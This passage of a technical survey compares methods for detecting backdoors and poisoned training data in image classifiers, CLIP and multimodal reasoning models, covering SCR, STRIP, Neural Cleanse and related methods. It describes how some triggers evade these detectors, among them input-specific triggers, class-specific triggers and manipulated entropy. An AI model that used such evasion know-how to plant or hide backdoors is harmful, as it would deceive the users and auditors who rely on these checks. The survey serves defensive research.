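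Pu and colleagues' method, MeCa, produces a similar network without any trusted images. It covers part of each image with a small patch of adversarial noise and measures how much the network's prediction changes. Predictions on poisoned images tend to change less, perhaps because the rest of the trigger is still visible. MeCa treats the images with the largest changes as clean, makes the network unlearn them, and continues training it on the rest. After several rounds, the network recognises the trigger but little else, and MeCa trains a new model on the images it misclassifies. Pu and colleagues reduced SIG's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 95.4% to 2.6%.

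### Predictions that change after smoothing

Zhao and Lao (2023), in *UltraClean*, found that predictions on poisoned images change more than those on clean ones when the whole image is smoothed. This is compatible with Pu and colleagues' result, because smoothing can weaken a faint trigger everywhere, while a patch covers only part of it. UltraClean makes two smoothed versions of each training image, x₁ and x₂, and compares the suspect network's probabilities f for all three:

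susceptibility = ‖f(x) − f(x₁)‖₁ + ‖f(x) − f(x₂)‖₁

The defender deletes the images with the highest susceptibility. On CIFAR-10, deleting 30% of the dataset removed 97.4% of the label-consistent poisoned images and reduced the attack success rate from almost 100% to 1.6%. On ImageNet, with 400 hidden-trigger images among more than a million, deleting 4% of the dataset removed 83.5% of the poisoned images.

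UltraClean detected SIG poorly on traffic signs. Deleting 10% of the dataset removed 9.5% of the poisoned images, and deleting 30% removed 39.9%, so the method was hardly better than choosing images at random. SIG's broad, gradual stripes probably survive smoothing. After the larger deletion, the attack success rate fell from 51.5% to 1.9%, but accuracy also fell by seven percentage points. Most of the poisoned images were still in the data, so detection alone can hardly explain the drop in attack success.

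### A shared shift in feature space

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for the trigger's effect on feature vectors. Their method trains a network on the suspect data and examines one label at a time. It subtracts the average vector for that label from each image's vector h, then finds the direction v in which the results vary most:

outlier score = [(h − average) · v]²

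The method deletes the images with the highest scores, which are suspected of being poisoned, then retrains the network. It deletes 1.5 times as many images as the maximum number the defender expects to be poisoned.

If the poisoned images all differ from the clean ones in the same way, they add variation in that one direction. When the researchers added poisoned automobiles to the "cat" class, the largest singular value, which measures variation along v, rose from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. The researchers also proved a condition under which the method separates the two groups reliably:

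‖average of clean − average of poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

Here ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The condition requires the averages to be at least 7.7σ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and at least 24.5σ apart if 1% is. The method may still work when the condition fails, but the larger distance required at 1% helps explain why a small number of poisoned images is harder to find.

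In tests with 500 mislabelled images added to one class, filtering left at most seven of them. Tran and colleagues designed the method for such images, which depend on the trigger for their label and usually look unlike the rest of the class. A clean-label image may differ from its class much less. Clean images also vary within a class; for example, birds in flight differ from birds on branches. If that difference is larger than the trigger's effect, the method will give its highest scores to unusual but clean images.

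Spectral Signatures had uneven results on clean-label attacks. Zhao and Lao cite tests by Saha and colleagues in which it found no hidden-trigger images for eight of ten target classes. In Zhao and Lao's own tests on CIFAR-10, it found between 52% and 81% of the label-consistent images even when given the target class, and the attack still succeeded at least about 98% of the time. In tests by Qi and colleagues, it found 99.0% of SIG images but also flagged 28.6% of the clean images.

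### How SCR removes ordinary variation

Yang and colleagues designed SCR to subtract the ordinary differences between members of a class before looking for a shared shift. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and needs 30 trusted images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

SCR first tries to rebuild each image's feature vector from those of the trusted images with the same label. With h for the vector of the image under inspection and g_j for the vector of trusted image j, it chooses weights α_j that minimise

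‖h − Σ α_j g_j‖² + λ Σ α_j², with every α_j ≥ 0 and Σ α_j = 1

The rebuilt vector is a weighted average of trusted vectors, and each image gets its own weights. A bird flying over water might be rebuilt mainly from one trusted bird in flight and another on a lake. The λ term penalizes relying on too few trusted images.

The next step subtracts the rebuilt vector from the original:

residual r = h − Σ α_j g_j

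The trusted images don't contain the trigger, so mixing them should not reproduce its effect, which remains in the residual. But the residual also contains anything unusual about a clean image that the 30 trusted ones don't cover. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many residuals share. For each class, it fits a mixture of two groups:

distribution of residuals = (1 − π) × N(0, I) + π × N(u, I)

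N denotes a normal distribution with the given centre, and I means that the modelled spread is the same in every direction. The first group is centred on zero, as expected for clean images. The second has an unknown centre u and makes up an unknown share π of the class. Poisoned images should be shifted in roughly the same direction, whereas clean images may be unusual in many different ways.

Some clean classes have a shared shift too, so SCR compares the classes before examining individual images. For each class, it calculates the strength of the shift, U = ‖u‖ ÷ √d, where d is the length of the feature vector, and then

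Z = (U − median U of all classes) ÷ MAD

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the classes' U values and the median of those values. SCR examines individual images only in classes with Z above 10, and keeps every image in the other classes.

In a suspicious class, each image's score is the length of its residual in the direction of the shared shift:

score = (u ÷ ‖u‖) · r

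To set the threshold, SCR rebuilds each trusted image from the other 29 and scores it the same way. By default, the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average trusted score, so about 1% of clean images should exceed it if the trusted scores are representative.

SCR still uses the label to choose which trusted images to compare with the suspect one. While a content-label check tests whether a picture labelled "bird" shows a bird, SCR tests whether the picture is a normal member of the bird class. A bird with an added trigger may fail SCR's test even though its label is correct.

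### SCR compared with other detectors

Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight detectors on CIFAR-10. Most of these look for unusual patterns in the network's internal activity, while PSBD measures how randomly switching off parts of the network changes its predictions. The table shows the share of poisoned images found under the four clean-label attacks, followed by averages over these and eight dirty-label attacks. The attacks poisoned 10% of the target class, except for COMBAT, which poisoned half. All figures are percentages, and a dash means the detector failed to identify the poisoned class.

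| Detector | BAAT | COMBAT | Label-consistent | SIG | Poison found, all 12 attacks | Clean images flagged, all 12 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 0.2 | 14.1 | 95.8 | 2.6 | 74.1 | 19.9 |
| SCAn | – | 97.6 | – | – | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Beatrix | 89.6 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 81.2 | 3.9 |
| FLARE | 0.0 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 41.3 | 10.3 |
| AGPD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 71.2 | 4.1 |
| Confusion training | 100.0 | 90.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 80.3 | 2.8 |
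| SPECTRE | 97.0 | 37.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 86.0 | 3.1 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 90.6 | 95.6 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 83.2 | 5.0 |
| SCR | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 2.0 |

PSBD found at least 90% of the poisoned images in each of the eight dirty-label attacks but only 2.6% in SIG, where the labels are correct. Correct labels can therefore defeat a detector even if it never compares labels with content. PSBD did find the poisoned images in the label-consistent attack, perhaps because their adversarial perturbations make them resemble another class to the network, as mislabelled images do.

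On the four clean-label attacks in CIFAR-10, SCR was only slightly better than the best alternatives, confusion training and Beatrix, which found 97.6% and 95.9% of the poisoned images on average. SCR's larger lead across all twelve attacks comes mainly from the dirty-label ones, including two where confusion training found none. On CIFAR-100, SCR averaged 99.9% over nine attacks, compared with 68.8% for the next best detector. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 99.8% and 87.0%. SCR also found all the BAAT images in both datasets.

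False alarms are concentrated in the attacked class, so an average false positive rate of 2% can mean a much higher rate within that class. In the BAAT test on CIFAR-10, SCR flagged 2.4% of all clean images, or about 1,200. Only the target class had passed the screening, so all of these came from its 4,500 clean images. SCR therefore removed more than a quarter of the class's clean images, and fewer than a third of the images it flagged were poisoned.

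The retrained networks' overall accuracy was nevertheless within 0.3 percentage points of what the researchers got by deleting exactly the poisoned images, though accuracy on the target class was two to four points lower. The average attack success rate fell to 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on the two larger datasets. When the researchers instead deleted the same number of images from each class at random, the attacks succeeded between 60% and 94% of the time.

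### Why SCR screens the classes first

Without class screening, SCR found about the same share of the poisoned images, but the average false positive rate rose to 47% on CIFAR-10, 56% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on Tiny ImageNet, even though the threshold was still meant to flag only about 1% of clean images.

SCR fits the direction u to the residuals of the images it is inspecting. Even a clean class has some accidental pattern, and the fitted direction follows it. The inspected images then get higher scores in that direction than the trusted images, which were not used to fit it, so a threshold based on the trusted images is too low. The same effect may explain many of the false alarms in attacked classes. Screening limits the damage, and on three datasets without poison SCR flagged no class and deleted nothing.

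Detection also depends on SCR's other steps. When the researchers replaced each image's weighted average with the single nearest trusted image, SCR detected only 18.1% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and none on the other datasets. Scoring images by the size of the residual, regardless of direction, reduced detection to 70.2% on CIFAR-10 and 16.0% on CIFAR-100.

Screening assumes that the attack has a single target class, which stands out from the rest. SCR might still detect a few target classes among many, since they would hardly change the median. But if most classes were targets, a strong shift would be normal and the targets might not stand out. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work. Qi and colleagues tested confusion training on an attack in which the trigger moves each class to the next, and it found 86.6% of the poisoned images.

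SCR also assumes that the 30 trusted images are clean. If one of them contained the trigger, the method could give it a large weight when rebuilding poisoned images, and much of the trigger's effect would disappear from the residual.

### Why every detector needs an assumption

A trigger can also be something that belongs in the picture. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. A network trained on these images tended to classify other things with hats as cats. The researchers ask whether a detector should flag such pictures, since cats in hats are plausible and the labels are correct.

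An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a network trained on the original ImageNet label the picture "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 networks. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports small patches that act as triggers in networks trained on unpoisoned data.

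Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a backdoor trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. If honest photographers and an attacker could each have produced the same dataset, no analysis of that dataset alone can reveal which of them did. Classical methods for finding corrupted data avoid this problem by assuming that clean data follow a known kind of distribution, but nobody knows what kind of distribution natural photographs follow.

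The argument rules out a detector that works against every possible trigger. It doesn't prevent a defender from finding SIG's stripes, which rarely occur in photographs of birds. The methods in this section succeed where their assumptions hold:

| Method | Assumption | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| ABL | The network learns poisoned images faster than clean ones | Slowly learned triggers, or clean images that are just as easy |
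| Confusion training, MeCa | The trigger still predicts the label when ordinary content no longer does | Triggers that depend on ordinary content |
| UltraClean | Smoothing changes predictions on poisoned images more | Triggers that survive smoothing |
| Spectral Signatures | The trigger shifts features more than clean images vary | Subtle triggers in a varied class |
| SCR | Trusted images explain normal variation, and one class has an unusually strong shared shift | Triggers that trusted images can reproduce, or many target classes |

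Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength by how much one more training image with the feature improves the network's output on other images that have it:

strength(k) = output(k + 1) − output(k)

Here output(k) is the average result on images with the feature when k training images have it. A successful trigger has to be strong at some point, because a network trained without the poisoned images fails to give the target label, while one trained with them gives it reliably. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason to flag the weaker one first.

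The researchers estimated the strengths by training 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and recording how the presence of each training image affected the results on the others. They then searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another and deleted the 10% of the dataset with the highest scores. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, on test images with the trigger after this defence and two others. The last two attacks added the trigger to otherwise unaltered images of the target class.

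| Clean-label attack | No defence | Spectral Signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbations, lower poisoning rate | 75.6 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial perturbations, higher rate | 41.9 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Trigger only, lower rate | 71.7 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| Trigger only, higher rate | 52.1 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

The strongest-feature method worked against all four attacks, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by two to three percentage points. It also requires training 100,000 networks, which is impractical for most defenders. The method's assumption can also fail when too many images are poisoned. In one dirty-label test, half the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30% of the dataset, instead of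 half, solved the problem.

ISPL relies on the assumption that poisoned images don't help a network classify clean ones. That is reasonable for a truck labelled "bird", and perhaps for a bird altered to look like a truck to the network. But a bird image changed only by a pattern in one corner still helps the network learn what birds look like, which may be why ISPL did worst against the trigger-only attack at the higher rate.

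## Comparing an image with the label a trained model predicts

A clean-label attack leaves no wrong labels in the training set, but using the backdoor still produces a mismatch between an image and its predicted label. The attack success rate counts only images from classes other than the attacker's target, so each successful attack produces a prediction that contradicts the image's content. Turner and colleagues could plant a backdoor with correctly labelled images of birds, but the attack still succeeds only if the network classifies an image of something else, such as a truck, as a bird.

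To see this mismatch, the defender must either check every input during use or find a working trigger beforehand.

### Asking a second model about the prediction

The direct test gives the same image to an independent judge and looks up the judge's probability for the label that the suspect model predicted. With f for the suspect model, q for the judge's probabilities and τ for a small threshold, the rule is:

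flag x if q( f(x) | x ) < τ

Suppose τ is 0.01. The suspect model classifies a triggered truck as a bird, and the judge gives "truck" a probability of 0.95 and "bird" 0.001, so the rule flags the image. Without the trigger, the suspect model predicts "truck" and the image passes. A blurred van also passes if the suspect model predicts "automobile" and the judge gives "truck" 0.65 and "automobile" 0.30. The two models' top labels differ, but 0.30 is above τ.

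The rule applies regardless of the trigger's shape, how many classes it affects or whether the training labels were correct. The judge must recognise the picture despite the trigger, and it must run on every input for as long as the model is in use. The defender could replace the suspect model with a judge good enough to do the whole task, so the test is most useful when the judge can recognise many things, but only roughly. Such a judge might detect that a stop sign has been classified as a speed limit, but not that a speed limit of 50 has been classified as 80.

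*From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* uses vision-language models to make this kind of check. Buyers had no such models when Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) wrote *Neural Trojans*. They noted that someone who buys a network usually can't train a trusted copy to compare it with, so they trained ten simple classifiers, one for each handwritten digit, and rejected any image that none of the ten accepted. The backdoored networks gave the attacker's label to images of the digit 4 printed in computer fonts. Decision trees caught 99.8% of these images but also rejected 12.2% of ordinary digits. Support vector machines, another simple kind of classifier, caught 72.6% of the printed 4s and rejected 13.4% of ordinary digits.

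The networks misclassified only about 2.2% of ordinary digits, so most of the false alarms came from the weak classifiers used to check the images. Liu and colleagues' test also didn't use the network's prediction. If the classifier for 4 had accepted a printed 4, the image would have passed even when the network predicted 7. Comparing the accepted digit with the prediction would have caught that case.

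### Ordinary mistakes and shared backdoors

Even a perfect judge would flag the model's ordinary mistakes. If a model is 95% accurate and one of 10,000 inputs contains a trigger, the judge flags about 500 ordinary mistakes along with the triggered image. Liu and colleagues note that people accept occasional mistakes from neural networks, which makes Trojans harder to detect than malicious changes to hardware. An adversarial example produces the same mismatch between image and label in a model that has no backdoor. The defender may want to stop all of these predictions, but a flagged image alone doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

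The test can also fail if the judge and the suspect model have the same backdoor. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, warn that developers often use CLIP's image network unchanged in larger systems, which then inherit its backdoors. A classifier and a question-answering model that look independent may therefore share a backdoor, so the defender has to consider where the judge's parts and training data came from.

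### Blending the input with other images

Other tests look for unusual behaviour in the suspect model itself. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that an ordinary trigger works on almost any picture. It blends each incoming image with many others and examines the model's predictions. In one example, the predictions varied when a handwritten 8 was blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. When the same 8 carried the trigger, a small square in the corner, the network classified every blend as a 7, the attacker's target.

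STRIP measures this with entropy. For N blended copies of one input, where p_i(n) is the probability that the network gives class i for copy n, it calculates

H = (1/N) Σ_n [ −Σ_i p_i(n) · log₂ p_i(n) ]

The inner sum is zero if the network assigns all the probability to one class, 1 if it divides the probability equally between two, and about 3.3 if it divides it equally among ten. STRIP flags inputs with a low H. The formula measures how uncertain the network's prediction is for each blend, not whether the blends receive different labels. A network that gave every blend a different label with high confidence would also produce a low H, though predictions for blends of two clean pictures are usually uncertain.

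The defender sets the threshold using only clean images. On CIFAR-10 with one of the triggers, clean images had an average H of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Assuming a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.28 gives a false positive rate of about 1%, because that share of clean images falls below it. At that rate, STRIP missed no triggered images in four of five tests on digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. In the fifth, which used the square on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85%.

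The method also worked with a trigger that was 90% transparent and with a cartoon figure blended over the whole image. On a smaller network it missed up to 0.9% of the triggered images, but the network no longer gave most of these the target label, so missing them did little harm. Ten blends were enough on traffic signs and added about 6.1 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6 milliseconds. Running the blends in parallel could reduce this delay.

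STRIP doesn't use the training labels, so clean-label training does not defeat it directly. It can still fail if the resulting trigger is too weak to survive blending. When Nguyen and colleagues tested STRIP on a CIFAR-10 network poisoned with SIG, clean and triggered images had similar entropies. SIG's faint stripes cover the whole picture, so another image can partly hide them. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) similarly describes STRIP as effective when the trigger is in a corner or doesn't overlap too much with the main content. But STRIP can work despite overlap if the network responds strongly enough to the trigger, as the result with the cartoon figure shows.

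An attacker who controls the training can also manipulate the entropy. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the entropy of clean images became suspiciously high, but *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) later reported a backdoor that left the entropies of clean images and images with the trigger almost identical.

STRIP raises false alarms even when the model has no backdoor, because its threshold always flags about 1% of clean inputs. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) found that two other input detectors became much less accurate on clean models, and recommended testing the model for a backdoor before checking individual inputs.

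### Searching for a small change that works on every image

*Neural Cleanse* tests the model before use by trying to create a mismatch between images and their predicted labels. The defender takes correctly labelled images and looks for the smallest change that makes the network give all of them one particular label. Making a clean network label trucks, dogs and ships as "bird" should require a large change. If "bird" is the target label of a backdoor, a patch no larger than the trigger is enough.

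The search uses a pattern Δ and a mask m, whose values between 0 and 1 determine how much of the pattern replaces each pixel. For a candidate label t, it minimises

label loss for t on [ (1 − m) · x + m · Δ ] + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images x. The first part makes the change effective. The second adds up the mask's values and so penalises large changes, with λ adjusted until the change works on more than 99% of the images. The defender repeats the search for every label and compares the sizes |m|:

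anomaly index = |size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is again the median distance from the median. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes are normally distributed. A label is suspicious if its change is smaller than the median change and its index is above 2.

Suppose the sizes for ten labels are 15, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 97.5 and the MAD is 12.5, so the index is about 4.5 for the label with size 15 and about 0.9 for the label with size 80.

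Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one. In a face recognition network with 1,283 labels, however, the method flagged 23 clean labels along with the real target. Chance would produce roughly that many, since about 2.3% of normally distributed values, or 29 of 1,283, lie more than two standard deviations below the average.

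The recovered change can help the defender repair the network. The researchers added it to some clean images, kept the correct labels and trained each network for one more pass, which reduced the attack success rate to at most 6.7% in all six networks. The recovered change doesn't have to match the attacker's trigger exactly. In two networks where the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, the search found a change less than a sixth the size of the trigger, in a different part of the image.

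The search took 14.6 seconds per label on the face network, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping early for unpromising labels cut this to 1.3 hours. On traffic signs, the outlier rule failed when the trigger covered more than about 19% of the image, or when more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoors. With that many backdoors, the search still recovered the triggers, but too many labels had small triggers for any to stand out.

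The search can also work when the training labels are correct, because it uses only the finished network. It should detect a clean-label backdoor with a small corner pattern if the backdoor works reliably, but a pattern spread over the whole image may require a large mask. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports two attacks with hard-to-see triggers. Their highest indices on CIFAR-10 were 1.65 and 0.81, both below the threshold.

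*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand et al., 2026) adapts the search to faint triggers in CLIP models that an outside company has customised. It limits how much each pixel may change instead of penalising the changed area. For each label, it uses 1,000 unrelated, unlabelled images to find a change that raises the label's score above all others, then measures how often the change works on new images and how easily the search found it. It judged 47 of 50 models correctly. Its AUROC for separating backdoored from clean models was 0.973, while an adapted version of Neural Cleanse scored 0.495, no better than guessing.

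Jindal and colleagues warn that a search for a small change that works on every image can find adversarial noise instead of a planted trigger, so finding such a change does not prove an attack. *Neural Network Trojans Analysis and Mitigation from the Input Domain* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) calls Trojans that a network learns from clean data "natural Trojans". An outsider could exploit these too, so the defender may want to repair the network even if nobody planted a Trojan.

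### Triggers that vary by image or work on only some classes

STRIP and Neural Cleanse both rely on one trigger working on almost every image. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) introduced IAB, in which a trigger made for one image doesn't work on another. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time and evaded both tests. Neural Cleanse searches for a single change that works on all images, and the IAB model was trained not to respond to such a change. STRIP's blending alters the image, so the trigger probably no longer fits it.

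In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied triggers that work on only some classes. They first showed that when they poisoned traffic signs from a single class with an ordinary trigger, the trigger also worked on more than half of the images across all classes. It worked on 98.7% of random pictures that belonged to no class, so the network was responding to the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the picture.

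Tang and colleagues trained a network to respond to the trigger only when it appeared on signs from one chosen class. With 2.1% of the training data altered, the attack succeeded on 97% of those signs and 12.1% of the others. Neither STRIP nor Neural Cleanse was effective against it. STRIP blends the triggered sign with other pictures, which weakens the content that the backdoor also needs. Neural Cleanse searches across all classes for a small change that works on every image, and it finds none. In face recognition, such a trigger could make a network identify one dishonest administrator as the chief executive without affecting anyone else who wore it.

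Neural Cleanse can test each pair of source and target classes separately, which is how Wang and colleagues detected a backdoor between two digits. For 43 traffic signs, this takes 1,806 searches instead of 43. STRIP has no equally simple way to detect class-specific triggers. In Gao and colleagues' own test of such a trigger, the entropies of clean and triggered images differed, but a defender without triggered examples would not know where to set the threshold.

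A separate check of whether an image matches its predicted label avoids the problem because it doesn't require finding the trigger. If the image shows the administrator's face and the suspect network predicts the chief executive, the mismatch is the same whether the trigger works on one person or on everyone.

### Comparing CLIP's objects with a segmentation model's

Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, compared a backdoored CLIP model with a segmentation model, which divides a picture into regions and marks the objects in it. They trained CLIP on three million image-caption pairs and 1,500 poisoned ones, with "umbrella" as the target. The comparison uses three lists of objects for each picture:

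- L contains the objects that the suspect CLIP model reports for the whole picture.
- S contains the objects from L that the segmentation model can locate with enough confidence.
- R contains the objects that CLIP reports when it sees each located region separately.

The method keeps the objects that are in L but in neither S nor R:

suspicious objects = L − S − R

Suppose CLIP predicts "dog" and "umbrella" for a triggered photograph of a dog. The segmentation model finds only the dog, and CLIP predicts only "dog" when given that region alone. This leaves "umbrella" as a suspicious object. The method uses such results to choose images for retraining CLIP.

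The method detected between 87.4% and 90.1% of triggered images in four tests, each with 500 or 1,000 such images. Detection rates alone don't show how useful the comparison is, because it could also raise an alarm when the segmentation model overlooks a real umbrella. The check also isn't fully independent, because the segmentation model receives CLIP's list as its prompt and the suspect CLIP model produces the third list. If the trigger lies inside the dog's region, CLIP may report an umbrella there too, and the method would then remove "umbrella" from the suspicious objects. This may explain some of the missed images.

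This comparison should detect a backdoor even if the training captions were correct, because it checks CLIP's prediction when the trigger is present, not the training data. It should also work when the trigger varies by image or affects only some classes, since CLIP would still predict an object that the segmentation model can't find. Hossain and colleagues tested visible triggers and a nearly invisible one, but they poisoned the training data with wrong captions.

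### Detectors for multimodal models

Several newer methods compare images with text without using a second model to check the label. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024) presents BDetCLIP, which alters the class descriptions and measures how much an image's similarity to them changes. A clean picture of a truck matches an accurate description of a truck much better than it matches an altered one. The similarity changes less for an image with a trigger, because the trigger is usually a meaningless pattern that doesn't correspond to any of the details described.

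Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's CLIPGuard looks for the responsible part of the picture by masking one small area at a time and finding the areas that most affect CLIP's image vector. It fills in a region if doing so greatly changes the vector and its match with the predicted text. In the best case, it reduced the attack success rate to 1.05%. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) instead masks progressively more of the input and tracks how the image's vector changes. It requires no clean data or further training.

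When a model writes out its reasoning, a detector can compare its later answer with its own earlier reading of the image instead of relying on a judge. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model first recognises a stop sign correctly, and then the trigger diverts its reasoning to a different answer. The paper's detector, InertiaGuard, looks for a large change in the preferred answer during reasoning steps that depend on the image and show little uncertainty. This probably wouldn't help if the trigger made the model misread the sign from the beginning.

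For text classifiers, *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes a related check, Chain-of-Scrutiny, which gets an explanation from the suspect model and tests whether that explanation supports the predicted label. A backdoored model may produce a sound explanation of a text and then a label that doesn't follow from it.

*Beyond Static Cues* (2026) tracks the suspect model's attention to image and text, along with its output scores, over the first few words of a response. Its detector compares these measurements with those for similar harmless inputs, rather than comparing content with the answer. Against attacks that combine a visual trigger with a textual one, it reduced the average success rate to 5.2%, compared with 81.3% and 71.8% for two earlier detectors.

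*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tested a detector of unusual internal activity against backdoors built into the model's structure. On an image-text retrieval task, the detector caught 92.4% of the triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 9.9% of the clean ones. According to the paper, an alert identifies an input to inspect but doesn't by itself prove that the model has a backdoor. The defender can then find the word that contributes most to the alert, remove it and see whether the alert disappears.
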